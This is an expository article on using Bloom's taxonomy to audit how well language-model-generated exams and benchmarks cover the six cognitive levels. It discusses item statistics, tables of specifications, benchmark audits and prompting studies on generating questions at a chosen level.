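# Using Bloom's Taxonomy to Check the Cognitive Coverage of Automatically Generated Exams

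## What Bloom's six levels mean and what a generated exam is

Bloom's taxonomy sorts learning objectives, and the exam questions that test them, by the kind of thinking they call for. Its current version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. It is named after Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago who led the committee behind the first version, published in 1956. Teachers use it to plan courses and to check that an exam tests more than memory. People who generate exams with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it for the same check.

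A language model can write a thousand exam questions in an hour, and all of them may test recall. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 questions from ChatGPT-4o with 100 from a panel of 26 specialists, all meant for the entrance exam to emergency medicine training in Hong Kong. Drafting took 2 person-hours with ChatGPT and 71 without it. Six reviewers then sorted the questions by level. They classed 47 of ChatGPT's questions as remembering, 37 as understanding and 3 as analysis, compared with 28, 28 and 18 of the panel's. The reviewers knew which questions came from ChatGPT. The prompt had not asked for higher levels, so the figures only show what the model wrote by default.

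Klausner and Mark (2026), in *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions*, found an even stronger tilt toward the lower levels in graded pharmacy exams. An automated labelling tool put at least 96% of the ChatGPT questions in each run of the courses at remember or understand. Most of those questions came from GPT-3.5, now an old model, and the course director placed the human-written questions at the lowest level too. Human examiners have long favoured recall. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, notes that people who classified curricula and tests with the original scheme almost always found a heavy emphasis on it. Generated questions need not have this tilt, however. In graduate nursing education, *Can AI Write MCQs?* reports that ChatGPT's questions were rated slightly higher in cognitive level than an educator's, after people had refined and screened the output.

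Someone who generates a hundred questions can read them all and form an opinion. In *From Memorization to Creation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated and analysed 20,700 questions from six models, and a check at that scale has to rely on labels and counts.

### The 1956 taxonomy and its revision

Bloom originally hoped the taxonomy would save labour by helping universities pool their test questions in shared banks, which need labels that examiners in different places understand in the same way. A group of measurement specialists met about twice a year from 1949 and settled on six categories, ordered from simple to complex: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. In *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, Bloom likens the work to classifying the books in a library. The taxonomy leaves open how many questions of each kind an exam should have, just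 as a catalogue system covers every kind of book without prescribing how many of each the library should own.

A second group, which included Krathwohl, published the revision in 2001. They started from the grammar of learning objectives, which usually have a verb for what the student does and a noun for what the student does it to, as in "remember the law of supply and demand". The old knowledge category covered both the act of recalling and the kinds of thing a student might recall. The revisers separated the two and renamed all six categories as verbs. Knowledge became remember, comprehension became understand, application became apply, analysis became analyze, synthesis became create, and evaluation became evaluate. Create also swapped places with evaluate to become the top level.

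The nouns became a separate dimension with four kinds of knowledge. Factual knowledge covers terms and details. Conceptual knowledge covers how those details relate to one another in categories, principles and theories. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something and when to use a particular method. Metacognitive knowledge is knowledge about thinking, including one's own strengths and weaknesses as a learner.

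Crossing four kinds of knowledge with six processes gives a grid of 24 cells, and filling it in is itself a way to check coverage. Krathwohl applies the grid to a school unit on colonial America with four objectives. Students remember the parts of the British Parliament's Acts (remember, factual), explain their consequences for different groups of colonists (understand, conceptual), write a persuasive editorial in a colonist's voice (create, in both the factual and the conceptual rows) and edit it (evaluate, conceptual). The procedural and metacognitive rows stay empty, and a teacher who notices this can ask whether the unit should have taught a procedure for editing. Studies of generated exams mostly sort questions by the six processes alone, so their counts don't show that two questions at the same level may draw on different kinds of knowledge.

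### One passage, six questions

The levels are easiest to tell apart when the subject matter stays fixed. Take this short passage:

Bread dough rises because yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide. Yeast works fastest at about 35 °C and only slowly in a refrigerator, and it dies at about 60 °C. Salt slows it down.

The table gives one question for each level, next to the mental process Krathwohl assigns to that level. An item is an exam question together with its answer options and correct answer. The stem is the part that contains the question, and the distractors are the wrong options.

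| Bloom level | What the test taker must do | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieve knowledge from memory | At about what temperature does yeast work fastest? (a) 5 °C (b) 20 °C (c) 35 °C (d) 60 °C. Answer: c |
| Understand | Work out what a message means, for instance by restating, summarising or explaining it | Which sentence gives the cause of rising in other words? (a) Warm sugar swells. (b) Gas from the yeast inflates the dough. (c) Salt pushes the flour apart. (d) Water in the dough boils. Answer: b |
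| Apply | Use a procedure in a given situation | A baker mixes dough in the evening and wants it to rise as slowly as possible until morning. Where should it spend the night? (a) In a refrigerator (b) In a cupboard at 20 °C (c) Beside a stove at 35 °C (d) In an oven at 70 °C. Answer: a |
| Analyse | Break material into parts and find how the parts relate to each other and to the whole | A salted dough stood at 20 °C and an unsalted one at 35 °C. The unsalted dough rose faster, and the baker concluded that salt alone made the difference. What did the baker assume? (a) Salt feeds yeast. (b) Yeast dies at 35 °C. (c) The salted dough held more sugar. (d) The temperatures did not matter. Answer: d |
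| Evaluate | Judge something against criteria or standards | Which plan would give the best evidence that salt slows yeast? (a) Bake ten salted loaves and measure them. (b) Ask ten bakers. (c) Split one dough, salt one half and keep both at 35 °C. (d) Salt one dough and chill another. Answer: c |
| Create | Put elements together into something new | Design an experiment to find the temperature above 35 °C at which yeast begins to slow down. (Written answer) |

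The passage contains the answer to the remember item word for word. It states the answer to the understand item in different words, so a student who has memorised the sentences without understanding them may fail. The apply item describes a situation that the passage doesn't mention, but it is clear which fact to use. For the analyse item, the student has to break down the baker's argument and find the unstated part. For the evaluate item, the student has to judge four plans by a given standard, the strength of the evidence.

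The create item has no options because a student who picks the best of four finished experiment plans is evaluating rather than creating. Most items draw on more than one process. For example, a student must understand the four plans to judge them. The 1956 committee's rule was to file such items under the most complex class that fits.

Assigning any of the six labels requires an assumption about what the student has already learned. The 1956 committee found this when it sorted a large number of test questions and could not classify them without knowing, or at least assuming, what the examinees had been taught before. Bloom gives the case of two students who solve the same algebra problem. One saw the identical problem in class and solves it from memory, while the other has never seen it and reasons from general principles. Suppose a teacher spends Tuesday's lesson on the salted and unsalted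 doughs and names the baker's hidden assumption. On Friday, the analyse item is a recall item for that class, even though its wording is the same.

The committee's own worked examples take into account what students have already been taught. In one, a table shows that 47% of people in the poorest families received no medical attention during the year, compared with 14% in the richest, and the question gives the conclusion that poorer families are healthier. The student must identify the assumption behind this conclusion. The committee classifies the question as analysis, provided that the data and the problem are essentially new to the student. It classifies a question about how work changes as a society industrialises as knowledge, because it assumes that lessons had already stressed specialisation. The book also advises classifiers to try to solve each question themselves and note the mental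 steps they take. A person or program that labels a generated question from its wording alone is guessing what the class was taught, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong label.

### The claim that each level builds on the last

The committee chose the word "taxonomy" over "classification" because a taxonomy has to match a real order among the things it sorts, while a classification only has to be useful. In Bloom's notation, the simplest behaviour is A, the next class consists of behaviours of type AB, and the one after it of type ABC, so each class makes use of those before it. On this view, a student who can analyse can also apply, understand and remember. Exam data can test the resulting prediction that people should answer questions requiring only A correctly more often than questions requiring AB.

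The revision keeps the order of the levels but, according to Krathwohl, allows neighbouring levels to overlap. His example is that explaining, which belongs to the "understand" level, can be more complex than executing a routine procedure, which belongs to "apply". On a scale of complexity, the midpoints of the six levels would probably still rise from "remember" to "create".

Many studies group the six levels into lower-order (remember and understand) and higher-order (analyse, evaluate and create), but they differ on where the apply level belongs. Law and colleagues count it as higher-order, whereas *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026) uses the term only for the top three levels. In the Hong Kong comparison, 16% of ChatGPT's items and 44% of the panel's are higher-order if apply is included, and 3% and 18% if it is not.

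### How people generate exams, and what for

One main use of generated exams is testing students. In Hong Kong, the ChatGPT questions served as a mock exam, while Klausner and Mark graded students on about 100 ChatGPT questions across two courses. They asked ChatGPT for twenty multiple-choice questions for each lecture objective, and a content expert picked the usable ones. About three quarters of the chosen questions went into the exams unchanged.

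The other use is benchmarking, which means measuring how well language models perform. *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* (Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues, 2024) describes exams for systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model, which then answers the question. A company that wants such a system for its own manuals cannot learn much from a general benchmark, so the researchers generate an exam from the manuals and test each candidate system on it.

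Both uses follow roughly the same sequence of source text, generation, filtering and scoring, which Guinet and colleagues describe in the most detail. For one of their four exams, the source text was 1,249 web pages on fixing problems with Amazon's cloud services, which they cut into chunks of at most ten sentences. They gave a language model one chunk at a time and asked for a difficult exam question with four options and one correct answer. The prompt did not mention Bloom levels.

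A program filtered out questions that did not follow the requested format or that referred to "the documentation" or "the paper", which a test taker would not have. The wrong options, called distractors, caused the most trouble because the model tended to write ones that reworded the correct answer or were true but incomplete. The researchers measured how similar each option was to the source text and the correct answer, and dropped items whose distractors were too similar. They also shuffled the options, because the model had put the correct answer first about 40% of the time.

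A system's grade is the share of items it answers correctly. To help interpret the grades, the researchers also ran each language model without any documents. Mistral-7B, a small model, averaged about 51% over the four exams with the best of three prompts, while blind guessing gives 25%. Part of that score must come from what the model learned in training, so prior exposure makes Bloom's levels harder to apply to machines, as it does with students. Part may come from clues in the options, since always choosing the longest option scored between 36% and 42%.

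Bloom levels can be used both before and after an exam is generated. Before generation, the exam's maker can set a target distribution, the share of items the exam should have at each level, and prompt the model for an item at a particular level, called the item's intended level. After generation, a person or program reads each item and gives it an assigned level. The shares of items at each assigned level form the exam's coverage profile, and the check compares this profile with the target. Guinet and colleagues used the levels only after generation, to label items automatically. *ScIRGen* (2025), a machine-generated question set for testing retrieval systems on scientific research, includes a prompt for a language model to act as an expert in the revised taxonomy and sort each question into one of the six levels.

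### Measuring a single item

Scoring an exam produces a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test taker and a column for each item. The simplest statistic for an item is the proportion of test takers who got it right. In the Hong Kong study, this averaged 0.78 for ChatGPT's items and 0.69 for the panel's. Examiners often call it the difficulty index, which is confusing because a higher value means an easier item. Difficulty in the everyday sense is the proportion who got the item wrong, which averaged 0.22 for ChatGPT's items and 0.31 for the panel's. The candidates found the panel's items harder even though they took them three weeks later and had more time to study.

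Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. Law and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the proportion correct among the 27% of candidates with the lowest total scores from the proportion correct among the 27% with the highest. They regard 0.30 or more as good for a high-stakes exam and less than 0.20 as poor. ChatGPT's items averaged 0.22 and the panel's 0.26, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 24 candidates, each group had six or seven people, so one person's answer could change an item's value by about 0.15.

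*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* shows a clearer contrast in a larger sample of 159 medical students, with discrimination averaging 0.19 for the AI items and 0.29 for the human ones. Three of the AI items had negative values, meaning that weaker students did better on them than stronger ones. A wrong answer key can cause this, as can a distractor that tempts only well-informed students. Some researchers instead use the point-biserial correlation between success on an item and the total score. The systematic review *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* reports a pooled value of 0.29 for model-written items, but rates the certainty of that evidence as very low.

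Both kinds of statistic are informative only when test takers differ in their answers. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) describes low-stakes practice questions in data science lectures. About 70% had a proportion correct of 1, meaning that everyone who answered them chose the right option. The top and bottom groups score the same on such an item, so its discrimination is zero even if it is well written.

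Proportion correct has a further weakness, in that it mixes up the item with the group. An item that looks easy may simply have met a strong class. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that tries to separate the two by estimating the test takers' abilities and the items' properties together. Guinet and colleagues use the three-parameter version, in which the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly is

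P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−d(ability − b)))

In this model, b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. A test taker whose ability equals b has a chance of answering correctly that is halfway between the chance of guessing correctly and certainty. The parameter d is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises around that point. The parameter g is the chance of guessing correctly, which keeps even a very weak test taker's chance above zero.

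For an item with four options, g is 0.25. If b is 1 and d is 1.5, a test taker with ability 1 answers correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75/2, or about 0.63. The probability is 0.39 at ability 0 and 0.86 at ability 2. If d were only 0.5, the probabilities at abilities 0 and 2 would be 0.53 and 0.72, and the item would separate the two test takers much less well. The example also shows why difficulty depends on the group. A class in which everyone has ability 0 gets the item with d = 1.5 wrong 61% of the time, and a class in which everyone has ability 2 gets it wrong 14% of the time, although b is 1 for both.

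Nobody knows the abilities or the parameters beforehand, so a program searches for the values that make the observed grid of right and wrong answers most probable. Guinet and colleagues then repeatedly discard items with low estimated discrimination from the exam and refit the model. They track the gain with the item information function.

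## Choosing which levels an exam should cover

An exam in which half the items test recall may suit a vocabulary course but not a course in legal argument. Anyone who checks a generated exam therefore has to decide how many items it should have at each level for that course. They could split the items evenly over the six levels, or use an older method from test design, a planning grid called a table of specifications.

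### Filling in a table of specifications

The table has topics as rows, cognitive levels as columns and the number of items in each cell. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes (2013), in *Classroom Test Construction*, explain its purpose with an imagined exam. The class had compared the industrial North of the United States with the agricultural South, but the exam asks for Grover Cleveland's terms as president and the South's economic base. The Cleveland question is off topic, since the class had hardly discussed him. The question about the South is on topic, but it asks students to recall a fact when the lessons had asked them to make a comparison, so a teacher who plans by topic alone would catch the Cleveland question but miss this one.

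Fives and DiDonato-Barnes give each objective the same share of the exam as it had of class time. Suppose a baking course has 300 minutes of lessons and an exam of 20 items, so that every 15 minutes of lessons earn one item. The teacher goes through the lesson notes and adds up the time for each topic at each level. The class spent 30 minutes learning facts about yeast and temperature, which earns two remember items, and 15 minutes judging experiments on yeast, which earns one evaluate item. The full table might look like this:

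| Topic | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse | Evaluate | Create | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast and temperature | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Salt and sugar | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shaping and baking | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The bottom row gives the target distribution: 25% remember, 20% understand, 30% apply, 15% analyse, and 5% each for evaluate and create. A generated exam can match that row and still not follow the plan, for instance if all five remember items are about yeast. The check should therefore compare each cell with the plan, as well as the totals.

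Short exams make the cells hard to fill. With 10 items instead of 20, seven cells in the baking table would get half an item each, and the teacher would have to choose which to keep. The worked example in Fives and DiDonato-Barnes, a fifth-grade history unit with 12 objectives and a 10-item test, leaves out two objectives for this reason. They accept the omissions because any test only samples what students know. A language model can write enough items to fill every cell, so the exam writer can keep a large bank with full coverage even if each student sees only part of it.

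The history example uses two levels instead of six and counts *apply* as higher-order. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes argue that teachers have little time and find it difficult to sort items into six levels. Even with two levels, people can disagree about where an item belongs. Their table puts "interpret information in a circle graph" and "explain how backcountry settlers adapted" in the higher column, although the 2001 revision lists interpreting and explaining under *understand*. Moving those two items to the lower column would leave the test with three higher-order items instead of five.

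An experiment suggests that the cognitive levels in a table of specifications are harder to follow than the topics. DiDonato-Barnes, Fives and Krause (2013), in *Using a Table of Specifications to Improve Teacher-Constructed Traditional Tests*, randomly assigned 53 undergraduates to build a test with or without the table. Those who had it filled it in accurately and chose items on the right topics, but they struggled to choose items at the specified level. Their tests matched the content of the unit better than the comparison group's, but did not match the thinking it called for any better. A language model given a table of specifications may have the same difficulty, so the finished items still need to be checked.

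### Three possible targets

Even shares suit an exam meant to compare performance across levels, because each level then has enough items for a usable score. If a test taker gets 70% of the items at one level right, the standard error of that score (the typical size of its chance error) is about 5 percentage points with 100 items and about 14 with 10. A 10-point gap between two levels could therefore easily be due to chance if one of them has only 10 items. Even shares are also convenient for benchmarks because they don't have to be based on a course or an earlier exam. But they treat the six levels as equally important, and few subjects or jobs require as much creating as remembering.

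For a graded exam, the natural choice is to base the share of items at each level on the course objectives. Students can fairly expect to be tested on what they were taught, and a teacher can draw sounder conclusions from their marks. But any faults in the course carry over to the exam. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes accept this, and say that if the lessons focused on memorisation, the test should too. A benchmark has no lessons to draw on, so its maker has to base the shares on the intended use. For example, if users of a help system will mostly ask how to fix a fault, most items should be at the apply level. The purpose of the exam can also rule out some levels. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, kept only hard items at the apply level or above because easier ones did little to separate strong models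 from weak ones.

Matching the levels of an expert-written exam makes the generated exam comparable with one that people already use. This is the obvious target for a mock exam, since candidates want practice for the real exam, whatever its faults. It is weaker as a general standard because experts often write recall questions. *Constructing Multiple-Choice Items to Measure Higher-Order Thinking* (Scully, 2017) cites four studies in which subject experts classified existing multiple-choice items and placed the overwhelming majority at recall or recognition.

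*EduQG* (Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,397 multiple-choice questions that educators had written for OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. OpenStax supplied a Bloom level for 903 of them: 660 at remember, 114 at understand, 110 at apply, 19 at analyse and none at evaluate or create. Some of this tilt toward remember comes from how the questions were selected. The researchers left out subjects such as physics and algebra and dropped questions that asked for an opinion, which they think probably explains the two empty levels. They also dropped questions if an annotator could not find the answer in the chapter within 15 minutes, which favours questions whose answer is in the text.

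The table shows how much the choice of target matters. The Hong Kong column gives the levels of the specialists' 100 questions for the emergency medicine entrance exam.

| Bloom level | Even shares | Baking course | Hong Kong specialists | EduQG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 17% | 25% | 28% | 73% |
| Understand | 17% | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Apply | 17% | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| Analyse | 17% | 15% | 18% | 2% |
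| Evaluate | 17% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Create | 17% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A generated exam with 47% of its items at the remember level, like the ChatGPT exam in Hong Kong, has far too much recall when measured against the first three targets and too little when measured against the fourth.

### Whether multiple choice can test evaluate and create

The target for the top two levels also depends on the question format. Most generated exams use multiple choice because a program can mark it, and researchers disagree about the highest level of the taxonomy that multiple-choice questions can test.

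Scully argues that multiple-choice items can test levels up to analyse but doubts that they can test higher ones. Creating requires divergent thinking, in which no solution exists beforehand, but a multiple-choice item needs a fixed solution among its options. An item writer can ask students to "select the best plan", but Scully calls this "pseudo-assessment" because students do not have to come up with the plan themselves. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) accept this limit and write multiple-choice items only for the lowest four levels.

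The case for multiple choice comes largely from medical education. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place...*, reviews the literature and concludes that well-built multiple-choice and open-ended questions test higher-order thinking equally well. One multiple-choice example describes a 24-year-old woman who comes to hospital with nosebleeds, swollen lymph nodes, a rash and a mild fungal infection of the mouth. The student must work out the underlying problem, apply knowledge of its treatment and judge which of several treatments is most appropriate. Hift counts five of Bloom's six levels in this item, all but create. A teaching guide from Vanderbilt University also names evaluate as the highest level that multiple choice can measure.

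Both sides therefore have doubts about the create level, and they disagree mainly about evaluate. A multiple-choice item can test evaluation if that means only reaching the right judgement by a given standard. It can't if evaluation also includes choosing the standard and defending the judgement, because the student never writes a defence. For example, a student who picks the best of four plans for testing salt's effect on yeast may have compared their controls, or may have just ruled out three that looked implausible. Plausible distractors make elimination harder, but the student's answer still doesn't show which method they used.

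Comparisons of students' scores on the two formats have not settled whether multiple-choice questions can test higher-order thinking. Many studies found that multiple-choice and written questions measured different things, and readers usually took this as a weakness of multiple choice. Scully objects that these readers assumed the written questions tested higher-order thinking. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes give the example of an essay question that asks for four causes of the American Civil War, which tests only recall if students learned a list of four from the textbook. Scully reports that scores on the two formats had moderate to strong correlations when researchers compared items at the same Bloom level. *Assessment of Higher Ordered Thinking in Medical Education* attributes the bad reputation of multiple choice to poor item writing and adds that short clinical essay questions mostly test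 facts too.

A newer study found a difference between written and multiple-choice tests even when their Bloom levels matched. In *Constructed-Response Assessments Show Greater Differentiation by Learning Approach Than Selected-Response Assessments*, Ismail-Khan, Kumari and colleagues (2026) gave 109 first-year medical students in South India a written test and a multiple-choice test on each of eight topics. Six teachers had matched each pair of tests on content and Bloom level. Before the tests, the students filled in a questionnaire about whether they studied to understand or to memorise. Those who leaned more towards memorising got lower marks on the written tests, but the multiple-choice marks showed no significant link to either habit.

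The effect was small. A student who scored 10 points higher on the 40-point range of the memorising scale got about 0.4 fewer marks out of 10. The link between studying to understand and higher written marks was even weaker, and it was not statistically significant in one alternative analysis. The result suggests that two items at the same Bloom level can make different demands in different formats, but it does not separate out the "evaluate" or "create" levels.

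On this evidence, the maker of a purely multiple-choice exam should set the target for create at zero and say so. Evaluate can stay in the target if each item states the standard of judgement and one option clearly meets it best. Islam and colleagues do include multiple-choice create items, but on Scully's account these test whether students can recognise a good design. An exam that needs to test creating has to include written answers, which are expensive to mark. Hift cites one study in which marking the open-ended questions cost 300 times as much as marking the multiple-choice ones.

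### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Two teams checked how well the common benchmarks for language models cover the levels. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom’s Taxonomy*, took their benchmarks from the technical reports of six models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They counted each subtask of a benchmark separately, which gave 43 tasks. Two annotators with a background in computer science and no training in education labelled every task independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They placed 1 task at remember, 11 at understand, 15 at apply, 16 at analyse and none at evaluate or create. They also labelled the kind of knowledge each task involved, classing 9 as factual, 20 as conceptual, 14 as procedural and none as metacognitive.

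Huber and Niklaus suggest existing benchmarks for the evaluate and create levels, but complain that developers do not use such benchmarks consistently when they present a new model. For evaluate, they suggest Factcheck-Bench, which tests fact-checking. For create, they suggest TuringAdvice, in which a model writes advice and people judge whether it is helpful.

The two zeros depend on some debatable labels. In HumanEval, one of the 43 tasks, a model has to write a program from a description. The annotators placed it at apply, but GPT-4o, one of four language models that labelled the same tasks, placed it at create. GPT-4 placed six tasks at evaluate that the annotators had placed at analyse, including one where the model has to decide whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

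Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, had a language model label individual items from 23 benchmarks, which together contain about 247,000 items. They conclude that most of the benchmarks concentrate on remembering and understanding, with very little creating or metacognitive knowledge. Exam collections were the exception. AGIEval, which draws on admission tests, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had substantial shares of items at apply, analyse and evaluate. Zhang and colleagues measure balance against an even split and treat unevenness as a sign that benchmarks are out of line with human cognition. That does not follow, because nothing in the taxonomy implies that people use the six processes equally often.

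The audits found almost nothing at the create level, but their findings on remember conflict. Huber and Niklaus call it underrepresented, while Zhang and colleagues find too much of it. Chen and colleagues later obscure this disagreement by citing Huber and Niklaus as showing that benchmarks mostly target remember and understand, although those two levels account for only 12 of the 43 tasks in their audit.

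Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team labelled. A single label works for a task whose items are all alike. Many tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles that supplied 27 of the 43 tasks, are like this, and the model labellers rarely changed their label within a task. But counting each task equally gives odd weights. A puzzle about people swapping objects counts three times because it has versions with three, five and seven objects, while GSM8K, a set of 8,792 school maths problems, counts once.

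Giving a whole task one label hides the less common levels it tests. If half of a task's items test recall, 30% test application and 20% test evaluation, labelling the task by its most common level records only recall. If every task had this mix, a fifth of all items would test evaluation, but the audit would count none. Huber and Niklaus found such mixing in MMLU, a large collection of questions on academic and professional subjects, where one college biology item may require a simple fact and the next may require complex reasoning. All six model reports used MMLU, but it is not among the 43 labelled tasks, which may help explain why the audit found so little recall.

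Zhang and colleagues labelled single items, which avoids this problem but depends heavily on the labeller. They compared their labeller's labels on 800 items with those of three human experts and two other models, and found agreement of about 90% or higher. However, they counted two labels as agreeing if they were the same or one level apart. Under that rule, two people choosing among the six levels at random would agree 44% of the time. A labeller that labelled every item "understand" would agree with the others on every item they labelled "remember", "understand" or "apply".

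Such a check cannot confirm where understanding ends and applying begins, and the audits differ on that boundary. Zhang and colleagues describe their maths benchmarks, which include GSM8K, as dominated by remembering and understanding, whereas Huber and Niklaus's annotators and all four of their language models placed GSM8K at the apply level.

The few items at the top level also need checking. One item that Zhang and colleagues give as an example of "create" describes a teacher who develops a new class curriculum, then asks what role this shows. The correct option is "a constructor and developer of the curriculum". The explanation printed with the label is that developing a curriculum involves creating, but the teacher in the story does the creating, and the test taker only has to recognise the right description.

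## Generating questions at a chosen level

Once an exam has a target distribution of Bloom levels, a language model has to write items to match it. The simplest method is to name the level in the prompt. Exam makers also add definitions and example questions, or have the model work out a solution before it writes the stem. None of these methods is reliable enough for exam makers to assume that an item is at its intended level.

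Older question generators struggled with the higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy. In *Automated Educational Question Generation at Different Bloom's Skill Levels*, an early test of prompting language models for questions at a chosen level, Scaria and colleagues (2024) gave five models prompts of varying complexity. They concluded that the models could write good questions at different levels if the prompt contained enough information, though some did much better than others. Later studies measured how often the questions matched the requested level.

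### Naming the level in the prompt

For the largest part of *From Memorization to Creation*, Wang and colleagues took about 1,400 existing computer science questions on data structures, each labeled with a Bloom level. They showed each question to six models and asked for a new question on the same topic and at the same level. One version of the prompt stated the original question's topic and level, while the other left the model to infer them. Five of the six were small open models, much weaker than the best models of 2026.

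Three other models screened out new questions that repeated the original, were unclear or could not be answered. Wang and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 (remember) to 6 (create) and, for each remaining question, subtracted the intended level from the assigned one. They call a difference of one level in either direction a drift, a rise of two or more a leap, and a fall of two or more a regression. Their overall score is the average absolute difference.

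Suppose someone asks a model for five apply questions, and the levels assigned to its questions are apply, apply, analyse, create and remember. The differences are 0, 0, +1, +3 and −2. Two of the five questions match, so consistency is 40%, and the overall score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 2)/5, or 1.2. The score treats every step between neighbouring levels as equally large, an assumption that is not part of the taxonomy.

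When the models had to infer the level, 32% to 40% of their usable computer science questions matched it, compared with 36% to 58% when the prompt named the level. A model that always wrote apply questions, the most common level among the originals, would have matched about 26% of the time. Naming the level raised the match rate by 10 to 18 percentage points for five of the six models and made almost no difference for the sixth, Baichuan2.

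Wang and colleagues conclude that naming the level also strengthened a tendency to aim too high, because leaps made up a larger share of the mismatches for every model. But there were fewer mismatches for most models, so a larger share of them need not mean more leaps. Multiplying the two figures gives leaps and regressions as shares of all usable questions:

| Model | Match, level inferred | Match, level named | Leap, inferred | Leap, named | Regression, inferred | Regression, named |
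|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 37% | 51% | 30% | 29% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 58% | 31% | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 37% | 36% | 28% | 34% | 14% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 44% | 37% | 32% | 12% | 7% |
| InternLM3-8B | 33% | 43% | 36% | 37% | 11% | 3% |
| Spark3.5-Max | 37% | 47% | 24% | 28% | 18% | 8% |

Naming the level mainly helped prevent questions that were far too low. These regressions became rarer for all six models. Leaps, or questions that were far too high, became more common for three models and less common for the other three.

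The table also shows that, with the more specific prompt, leaps rose from 53.63% to 65.16% of InternLM3's mismatches. The paper presents this as one of its main results, an 11.53% rise in the proportion of higher-order output. But as a share of all usable questions, leaps rose by only about one point, and a leap need not end at a higher-order level, since a question that moves from remember to apply counts as one.

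Some of the measured mismatch is probably labelling error. The intended levels came from a list of verbs, and the automatic levels agreed with human ones on only 47% of a smaller set of social science questions. Comparing the two prompts is more informative than looking at the exact match rates, because the same labelling method applied to both.

### Adding definitions and examples

A prompt can also explain the target level and include example questions at that level. Tourigny, Acosta Simancas and colleagues (2026) did both in *A Rigorous Evaluation of Agentic Large Language Model Workflows*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the lecture transcripts of a third-year engineering course and generated more than 1,500 multiple-choice questions over several experiments. The model first listed topics suited to the target level, then wrote a question on each topic and revised the questions to remove writing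 flaws. "Agentic" refers to this sequence, in which the model acts on its own earlier output.

The final set had 150 questions, 25 for each level. According to a separate automatic labeller, only 36% were at the requested level, and most of the others were below it. Writing all 150 at a single level would have given a match rate of 17%. Tourigny and colleagues suggest that the mismatches arose partly because they first tuned their prompts for recall questions and only later extended them to the higher levels.

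One of their examples shows how a topic can lower a question's level before the model writes the question. The prompt asked for comprehension, the 1956 name for understand. One topic the model listed was the key feature that sets RISC-V apart from proprietary instruction sets. (An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out.) The model then wrote a question asking for that feature and gave the correct answer as RISC-V being openly available for public use. A student who heard this in the lecture can answer from memory.

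The revision step did not correct this. The model flagged two distractors for using "consistently" and "always", since sweeping words often give away a wrong option, and a third for describing hardware when the question was about an instruction set. It then wrote better distractors and left the stem unchanged. The new version is harder to guess but tests the same fact. The model did not check the question's level because the revision prompt covered only writing flaws.

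Writing flaws were also more common at most of the higher levels. Tourigny and colleagues consider a question acceptable if it has fewer than two flaws. All 25 questions written for the lowest level met this standard, compared with 54% across all six levels and about 45% across the five higher levels. An exam maker who discards the questions that fail this standard will therefore lose mostly higher-level ones.

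When the computer science questions missed the requested level by a wide margin, they were usually too high, whereas the engineering questions were mostly too low. The question format may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues requested questions without answer options, so a model could easily produce ones that called for a design or a comparison. Tourigny and colleagues needed questions with one correct option, which are harder to write at the top levels. But the two studies also used different models, subjects and labellers, so it isn't possible to tell from them which difference mattered. Because the direction of the error varied, an exam maker can't correct for it by always requesting a level higher or lower than the one wanted.

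A model given an example question may copy it. About a quarter of Qwen2.5's computer science questions were too similar to the example when the model had to infer the topic and level from it, compared with only 1% when the prompt stated both.

### Working out the solution before the question

FLAME, a system by Islam and colleagues, turns textbooks into multiple-choice benchmarks. They used it to make one each in machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. A domain expert chooses the textbooks, and the system removes the end-of-chapter exercises so that the new questions don't imitate them. A "designer" model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then summarises each chapter as concepts, rules and procedures, and records which depend on others.

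Each item has a Bloom level and a requested difficulty, and FLAME allows only some combinations. Items at the *remember* level must be easy, and those at *understand* can be easy or medium. *Apply* items can have any difficulty, while *analyse*, *evaluate* and *create* items must be medium or hard. The vast majority of easy and medium items in early trials were straightforward, such as requests for a definition, so the final benchmarks contain only hard items at *apply* or above.

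This is a reasonable choice for ranking models, but it means the benchmarks leave out the two lowest levels by design. They also show that generated questions can miss the requested difficulty, just as they can miss the requested level. The designer aimed for hard questions throughout, but experts who reviewed a sample found that its questions ranged from easy to hard.

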